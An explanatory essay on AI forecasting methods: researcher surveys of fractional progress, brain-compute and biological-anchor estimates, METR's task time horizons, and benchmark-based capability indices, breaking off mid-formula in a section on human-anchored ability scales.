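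Human ability is still the relevant scale for forecasts about jobs, because employers have designed jobs around what one person can do. But employers can also divide a job up and automate only some of its tasks. Once Fable 5.1 could usually produce acceptable basic charts in one attempt, Epoch removed that task from its test and began to automate it in its daily work, while staff kept doing their other tasks.

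## Can one forecast from the distance left to the human brain or mind?

A forecaster can accept that AI's abilities are uneven and still treat the human level as an endpoint, asking how far machines have left to go. Forecasters have estimated this distance by asking researchers what share of it their field has covered, and by comparing the computation machines perform with that of a human brain.

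### Asking researchers how far they have come

In August 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, attended a conference on probability methods in AI. He was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that described simple videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing an important event in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson, 2012), he guessed that over the previous twenty years his part of the field had come 5–10% of the way to human ability, without noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with twenty years' experience roughly agreed.

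If a field covers a share f of the distance in y years and keeps that pace, the whole distance takes y / f years. Hanson's figures give 20 / 0.10 = 200 years or 20 / 0.05 = 400 years. Counting from 1992, machines would reach human ability between 2192 and 2392. Hanson concluded there was probably "at least a century to go", and perhaps many centuries.

Hanson kept asking researchers about progress in their fields until 2017. Melanie Mitchell estimated progress towards human-level AI at 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie at 20% for language processing, and Aaron Dollar at less than 1% for robotic grasping. Hanson wanted people to judge each field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it to fit whatever had since gone well. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates all the answers in the same way and gets a median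 date of 2392.

Human-level AI has no agreed arrival date, so nobody can check the whole poll yet, but a rough check is possible for language. Extending Cardie's 20% in a straight line from 2013, when she answered, gives human-level language ability in 2093. In 2025, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on a test that Hendrycks and colleagues based on the abilities of an educated adult. By that standard, the projected date was 68 years too late, even though Cardie's answer was one of the more optimistic ones.

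The extrapolation assumes a steady pace. Suppose instead that a field's pace doubles every five years. In its first twenty years it covers 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of distance. If that is 5% of the way, the whole distance is 300 units, and the field finishes after about 41 years. It has about 21 years left, whereas the extrapolation gives 380.

Hanson's first respondents may have been right that their fields had not sped up, since programs became much better at recognizing objects only around 2012. In 2015 and 2016, three of the people he asked said progress had accelerated in the previous few years.

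AI Impacts put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2016, and 67% reported acceleration. Extrapolating their answers gives a median of 36 years from 2020. The median is 24 years for researchers with less than ten years in their field and 142 for the eight with at least twenty. Acceleration would produce this pattern, because the more experienced researchers included slow early decades in their averages. AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen.

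Hanson also gave his respondents no unit for distance, and the forecast can depend heavily on the unit. In chess, programs had by 1979 covered 57% of the range between a beginner and Kasparov in rating points, but only about 1% in expected results against him. An expert who thought in ratings would have divided 22 years of progress by 0.57 and predicted a machine champion for about 1996, a year before Deep Blue won, while one who thought in results would have predicted a wait of more than 2,000 years. A straight line works only for the ratings, because they rose fairly steadily. A researcher who just feels that the field is 5% of the way there can't know which kind of scale that feeling follows.

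Hanson later wrote that people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain", because our minds feel simple to us. He was explaining why he did not expect AGI until around 2150. But if people judge the distance badly, their estimates are weak evidence for a late date as well as an early one.

Grace (2015) pointed out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that researchers who named a date directly gave much earlier dates, typically thirty or forty years away. One explanation she considered was that Hanson's small sample happened to include slow fields or people who were hard to impress. The 2016 survey supports this explanation, since both kinds of question gave a median of 2056.

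### Counting the brain's operations

The distance left to the human brain can be measured in computing power. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to do everything a brain does. He was working for the foundation Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

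Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. He compared estimating this from the brain to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to build such a bridge, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

In 2020 a $10,000 chip could perform up to 10¹⁴ operations a second, so ten of them already matched his estimate. However, a machine also has to learn. A person reaches the age of about 30 after a billion seconds, so the brain's computation up to that age is

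10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

According to Erdil, the largest AI training runs passed this figure in about 2023. Since there was no superhuman AI at the time, he infers that machines still had worse learning algorithms than the brain in many areas.

Early forecasters compared machines with the brain only on hardware speed. In 1988 Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations a second and expected human-level AI by about 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) notes that supercomputers reached that speed before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. In 1999 Kurzweil estimated 10¹⁶ operations a second and predicted human-level AI for 2029. Both men recognized that a machine would also need the right software, and argued separately that people would be able to create it.

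Kurzweil's date is still three years away. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) gives a range for current expectations from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and his date falls within it. Even if the date proves correct, it would only weakly support Kurzweil's method, because Moravec reasoned in much the same way and was at least 16 years too early.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, tried to account for the computation that learning requires. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's guide to her method, she asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and when a developer could afford it.

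For the first question she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
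| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the chance that all six anchors were much too low. The lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the simple product, 10²⁴, partly because the machines people build tend to be less efficient than nature's.

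The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. A program that predicts the next word finds out almost at once, but one that learns to run a company might wait years. For the three horizon anchors, Cotra calculated

training computation = F × H × N,

where F is the number of operations per second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds, and N is the number of such stretches of experience the network needs. She set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. N grows with the size of the network. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible for H, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

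For the second question, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

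When Cotra announced the draft, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux". Many people relied on them anyway. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, cites a 2023 survey in which her work was the second most common source that people deferred to on when transformative AI would arrive.

### One bad input

By 2026 Alexander thought a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible. He compared Cotra's inputs with what had happened since, using John Crox's 2025 assessment of Tom Davidson's later version of her model. Cotra had forecast spending and hardware prices well. But she had expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more effective each year, and the actual gain was about 200%, a tripling. Because of this and smaller errors, she had forecast that effective computation, the amount of computation multiplied by its efficiency,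 would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

A simplified version of the model shows how much each error matters. Alexander describes AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude away in 2020. If effective computation grows by a factor of g each year, covering that distance takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
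| Only the algorithm input corrected | 8.3 | 13.1 | 2033 |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |

The algorithm input alone accounts for eight and a half of the ten years between the first and last dates. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected price and spending trends to slow eventually. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's full model gives 2030.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then lowered the rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on transformative AI. Measured in doublings, this adjustment explains about 30% of the gap between her rate and the true one. The other 70% comes from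 the choice of task, because later research found much slower algorithmic progress on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, than on hard ones.

None of these mistakes involves the brain, but a human standard did affect Cotra's date in another way. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a person can do by remote work. By 2022 she thought a system that could automate most AI research would be enough, since it could speed up the rest. This was her main reason for moving her median to about 2040.

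### Was the brain the wrong starting point?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021, in an invented dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive the year computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and machines use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and he argued that they use computation just as differently. How much computation a machine needs depends on what its builders know, which we can't learn from biology. Because that knowledge grows, he expected estimates of this kind to be too high.

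Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption that better algorithms only halve the computation needed every two to three years. If that had held in the past, someone with the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go using 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. He found this unbelievable, since researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. This is a strong objection to assuming that every new method only reduces the computation an old one would need.

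Alexander replies that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared, and that AI since 2020 has improved largely through more computation, as Cotra assumed. He grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before 2050. He also defends the odd mixture of anchors, arguing that the highest and lowest cancel out and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

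A critic who replied to Alexander in 2026 still objected to the evolution anchor, most of which consists of the nervous systems of tiny worms. The critic took its inclusion as a sign that Cotra's method of estimation was no longer grounded in reality. An equally doubtful estimate at the other end does not fix that problem. The critic also counted models that reason at length before answering as the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

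The date of transformative AI will help settle the dispute. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. If training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, grows 10.7-fold a year, the best models of 2026 have the equivalent of about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms. If that is enough for transformative AI, every anchor except the lifetime one was too high, most of them by a factor of thousands or more, as Yudkowsky would expect. By 2030 the best models would have the equivalent of about 2 × 10³³ operations, which is between the genome and medium-horizon anchors. If transformative AI arrived then, it would mean that estimates of the required compute based on the brain were roughly right.

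A rough estimate of size can still be useful because computation grows so fast. If Cotra's target is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by 5.4 years at her growth rate and 2.9 years at the actual one. A small error in a felt distance can move the date much further. A researcher who says 1% of the distance has been covered, when the true share is 5%, turns an estimate of 400 years into 2,000. Holden Karnofsky defends a more modest use of Cotra's method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

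The brain is also proof that an ability is possible, which is most useful when forecasting tasks that machines cannot yet do at all. Dollar's answer of less than 1% implies that robotic grasping would take more than 2,000 years, but children learn to grasp within a few years, using brains that machines can already match in computation. Forecasters can't derive a date from this, because evolution took a very long time to find the brain's learning algorithm.

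Erdil tried to allow for that search in March 2025. He assumed that finding an algorithm as good as the brain's would take more computation than people had already used, which was at most about 10³⁰ operations, but no more than 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for evolution. He gave each order of magnitude in between an equal chance. A thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 orders, or 20%. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, which left a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He considered that too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation than a brain does.

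## Does measuring tasks by human working time solve the problem?

The task time horizon rates an AI system by the length of task it can complete. Unlike measures of the distance to the human mind, it needs no defined endpoint. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in March 2025, and forecasters soon relied on it heavily. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

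### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files contains commands for a computer, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trades on past data takes eight hours.

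They then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, over more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The researchers had no usable times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

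Next, each AI system tried every task about eight times, and the researchers scored each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the system's results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

P is the system's chance of completing a task that takes people time t. The researchers choose h and β for each system so that the curve best fits its results. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. β describes how sharply P falls as tasks get longer.

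In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average β on these tasks is about 0.6. Each doubling of a task's length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or 1.8. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of one hour. To succeed 80% of the time, it needs odds of four to one, so

0.6 × log₂(60 / t) = ln 4 = 1.39.

This gives 60 / t = 5, so t = 12 minutes. The same system would complete 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

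### The trend since 2019

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that they had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

A forecaster can extend such a trend with the formula

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d),

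where H₀ is the current horizon, m the number of months ahead and d the doubling time in months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 91 times o3's horizon. Reaching it takes log₂ 91 = 6.5 doublings. At seven months each, that is 46 months, which gives a date of early 2029. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031. They also suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, and a doubling time of four months gives mid-2027.

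Later measurements supported the faster pace. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. Changing the tasks lowered the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the trend depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

By May 2026 the best models had also reached the limit of what the new task set could measure, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

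METR then added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results for public models in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. If horizons keep doubling every four months, a 16-hour horizon will grow to a month of human work in 3.4 doublings, or 13 to 14 months.

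The full title of their update adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because timing people on long tasks takes so many hours of work. Timing four people on a single month-long task would take 668 hours, so all the human working time in the original study would cover fewer than four such tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. To reduce the need for timing people, *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating a task's difficulty from AI results and converting it into human time. But the conversion assumes a stable relationship between human time and difficulty for AI, which new timings would help to check.

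Other abilities are hard to score at all. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial advance on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

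### What the measure fixes

No point on the time horizon scale marks "human level", so a ten-hour horizon doesn't put a model some percentage of the way to a person. Forecasters can choose the length that matters for their purpose, such as a day, a week or a month, and ask when horizons will reach it.

The scale is also long enough to show a trend. A typical benchmark is too hard for one generation of models and too easy for a later one, so it measures only a few years of progress. METR's original tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, so the researchers could compare GPT-2 with models released six years later.

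This kind of extrapolation can be robust to large errors in the human times. Suppose every task takes people a tenth of the time METR recorded. Every horizon is then ten times too long, but the doubling time stays the same. The date for reaching a given length moves later by log₂ 10 = 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at four months each. By contrast, an expert's guess about what fraction of the way to human ability a field has come can shift a forecast by centuries.

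Human ability becomes the finish line again if someone uses time horizons to predict AGI. In METR's (2026) list of the measure's limitations, Thomas Kwa noted a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon. A system that could complete at least half of the tasks people can do, however long they were, would never fall below the 50% success rate that defines the horizon. Steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon, so if the argument is right, growth would eventually have to become faster than exponential to reach AGI.

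Nobody knows when that will happen. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzed the results and found that four different growth curves fitted them equally well. Horizons reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 if they double at a steady rate, but could do so as early as July 2028 under one kind of accelerating growth. Kwa points out that changing the assumed acceleration can move the AI Futures Project's date for a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

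### Whose working time?

People who know a piece of software can fix it much faster than people who have never seen it. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some problems from METR's code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as something that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. METR chose this comparison because an AI system also starts without background knowledge. A manager who instead pictures what an experienced employee could do in two hours will overrate the system.

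Even people with similar experience can take very different amounts of time on the same task. METR (2026) estimated in March that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time is overstated. Correcting for this might shorten the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

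ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Kwa says METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

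That analysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If METR had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and horizons would have grown faster than measured. An error that varies with task length matters more to a forecaster than one that affects every task equally.

Horizon estimates also depend on how motivated the human participants are. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon differently, as the point where AI and human results intersect. The figure in the title depends on METR's existing human results. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by this method would be only 35.9 minutes. However, the estimated date for AI to match people would move only from early to late 2026.

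### Does human time track difficulty for AI?

A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. This assumption is a form of human projection, and METR tested it on its own tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates.

This is a much closer relationship than researchers have found within single school or science tests. This is partly because METR's tasks vary so widely in length, with a 30-hour task taking about 100,000 times as long as a one-second task. Another plausible reason is that a longer task usually has more steps, and a system can fail at any of them. METR credits the philosopher Toby Ord with this observation. His *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also acknowledges exceptions, since AI quickly does some tasks that take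 people a very long time and fails at some simple spatial puzzles.

Difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with human working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

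In METR's January figures, horizons doubled about 6.5 times, from 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Just over three of these doublings came before models reached 30 minutes, so almost half of the growth was in the range where longer tasks were barely harder. But horizons have kept doubling every few months well beyond 30 minutes, so that range cannot explain the whole trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth has been exponential.

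*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the broader objection that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody can show that a doubling of the time horizon always represents the same improvement. Forecasting when AI will complete week-long tasks does not require equal units, provided the trend continues. However, the trend could speed up or slow down if very long tasks are easier or harder for AI than the existing pattern suggests. METR itself calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty.

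### How precise is one model's horizon?

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He considers it pointless to ask whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of its predecessor.

*How to game the METR plot* objects that people drew large conclusions from results on just 14 tasks. In its example, the fitted curve put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, although the model completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It completed none lasting two to four hours. METR has since added long tasks, which narrowed the confidence intervals but left them wide.

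Because of the choice of curve, a better result can lower the calculated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026. When METR changed the model's record so that it had no failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the calculated horizon fell to 9 hours. The original failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

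Estimates of the 80% horizon vary the most. In METR's own tests, reasonable alternative curves raised it by up to 100% for recent models. According to the Bayesian reanalysis that compared growth curves, however, METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A forecaster who needs reliable systems should therefore trust the published 80% figures less than the 50% ones.

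### Horizons outside software

In July 2025 METR applied the idea to nine existing benchmarks, often with estimated human times.

| Type of task | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
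| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

A 40- to 100-fold gap is five to seven doublings. At four months per doubling, AI's ability to use a computer through its screen was about two years behind its ability in software and mathematics. A forecaster who used the software horizon to predict when AI would do office work with a mouse would have been roughly two years too early. For self-driving, the slow growth matters more, because a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years at 20 months per doubling.

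Questions about longer videos do not necessarily take more steps to answer, since a question about an hour-long film may concern a single scene. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but the length of a video is a poor guide to the work involved, so METR left video out of its main comparison. METR also found that the price of freelance programming jobs did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do them, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

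Even related technical work can give different horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a similar method on a separate set of machine learning problems and got 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about three times METR's figure, with a doubling time of 4.8 months. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Unlike much real work, METR's tasks have clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the system is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This suggests that time horizons for real work would be shorter but double at a similar rate. The evidence is inconclusive, because even METR's messiest tasks were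 tidier than most jobs.

Kwa also concedes that the selection of tasks may favor AI. METR mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within one or two years. Developers can train their models on any task that a computer can grade, so models may improve faster on such tasks than on the rest of a job.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from other benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes.

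Part of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Neither comparison uses a horizon that METR measured, and the companies may be counting the time of staff who know the work well. If so, the 5- to 18-fold difference between maintainers and contractors could explain much of the remaining gap. Still, the figures are a strong reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to work inside a company. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is a more serious problem for forecasts because they depend on the rate of growth.

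### A month-long horizon and a month of work

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that company heads have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, and that METR's chart is part of the argument for this. But the month in a one-month horizon is the time a person would need, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A one-month horizon would not mean that a system could take over an employee's job for a month or run for a month without help.

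A system also fails at many tasks shorter than its 50% horizon. With the average slope of 0.6, a system with a horizon of 167 hours would complete 80% of tasks that take people about 33 hours and 93% of tasks that take eight hours. If a month's work consisted of 21 separate eight-hour tasks, the system would fail at one or two on average. If the failures were independent, it would have only a 23% chance of completing all 21. Such a system would be very useful to an employer who could spot the failures with little effort. Where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, Kwa thinks a system may need to succeed more than 98% of the time before automation is worthwhile.

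Retrying a failed task does not always help. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employee whose work consists mostly of the kinds of tasks it always failed would get little benefit from a system with a 50% success rate.

A month of work is also not necessarily one month-long task. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could do them in parallel. Its long tasks are single projects, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another fault. A worker's month may contain few such projects and many short tasks that depend on knowing the customers, remembering an earlier conversation or persuading a colleague.

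Most projects that take people months involve working with others, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a system could replace a person on a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. He thinks there is no right answer, because none of the tasks he was describing involved back-and-forth with a person.

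## Can AI ability be measured without a human yardstick?

A task time horizon is still measured in hours of human work, even though the scale doesn't end at human ability. Researchers have proposed other measures whose units have less to do with people. To use one of them, a forecaster needs a steady trend and some idea of what an AI system with a given score can do.

### Universal intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg, one of the people who coined the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a maze, a chess opponent or anything else that a computer program can simulate and that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

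Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every such environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a 10-digit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-digit program.

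Nobody can compute this score, however fast computers become. Finding K requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those may run for a very long time without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever stop. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness published an approximation that tests an agent on a random sample of short programs. They used it to rank some simple learning programs, but forecasters have not adopted it.

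Even under this definition, people must choose the programming language, which affects how long each program is. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would be a very simple environment and would count heavily toward the score. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that this makes the score entirely subjective.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is much more practical because it needs only AI systems' existing benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method. The index combines about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, which stays informative for much longer than any single benchmark.

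Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1 and model A has a capability of 130. A scores 50% on the first benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 130. A scores 12% on the second. The formula gives 12% when C is 20 points below D, so the second benchmark's difficulty is 150. Model B has taken only the second benchmark and scored 73%, so its capability is 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, at 160. B can now be compared with A, and the formula predicts that B would score 95% on the first benchmark. In practice, a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the curves fit the known scores as well as possible. Ho and colleagues did this for about 200 models.

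Epoch AI sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and no person is placed on it. The numbers look like IQ scores but are unrelated to them. People still write the benchmarks and decide which to include. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without making it better in general.

The index would have supported a fairly good short-term forecast. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), scores rose about 18 points a year. A straight line through the two reaches 169 in early September 2026. The best model at that time, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166 according to Lee, so the line reached that score about two months too early. A line from GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023, through GPT-5 would have given 161, which is too low because progress sped up between those two models. Epoch AI dates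 the change to April 2024 and finds that the best score then grew almost twice as fast as before. Both lines are drawn with hindsight. Epoch AI has also since changed its statistical method, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, so small differences between old and new scores mean little.

Ho and colleagues also want to use the index for early warning that AI progress is accelerating. In simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Detecting this would matter if AI systems began to speed up AI research, and it requires no comparison with human researchers.

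### Scales built from task demands

A single overall score cannot show which tasks a model will fail. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore proposed 18 scales in 2025, called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Each scale covers one thing a task can require, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject. A language model uses written rubrics to rate how much of each a test question requires, from 0 to 5 or more. A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much as a time horizon is the task length at which it does so.

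Zhou's group then trained a program to predict from a question's 18 ratings whether a given AI system would answer it correctly. Microsoft, which took part in the research, reported an accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Judging that figure requires knowing how often the systems answered correctly, because always predicting success for a system that gets 80% of questions right would be 80% accurate. The ratings also gave better predictions than methods based on the wording of the questions, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task. The program predicts how existing systems will do on new questions, and predicting how a future system will do also requires estimating its abilities from a trend.

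People wrote the rubrics, and the levels are roughly tied to human ability. Each step up was supposed to mean that about a tenth as many people in the world could answer the question, but nobody had checked this against data.

### Anchoring the scales to everyone

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, a group that includes Hernández-Orallo, tried to check it. They want to keep people as the reference but replace the usual handful of students or crowdworkers with the whole human population. If a share p of all people would answer a question correctly, its level is

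L = −log_B(p).

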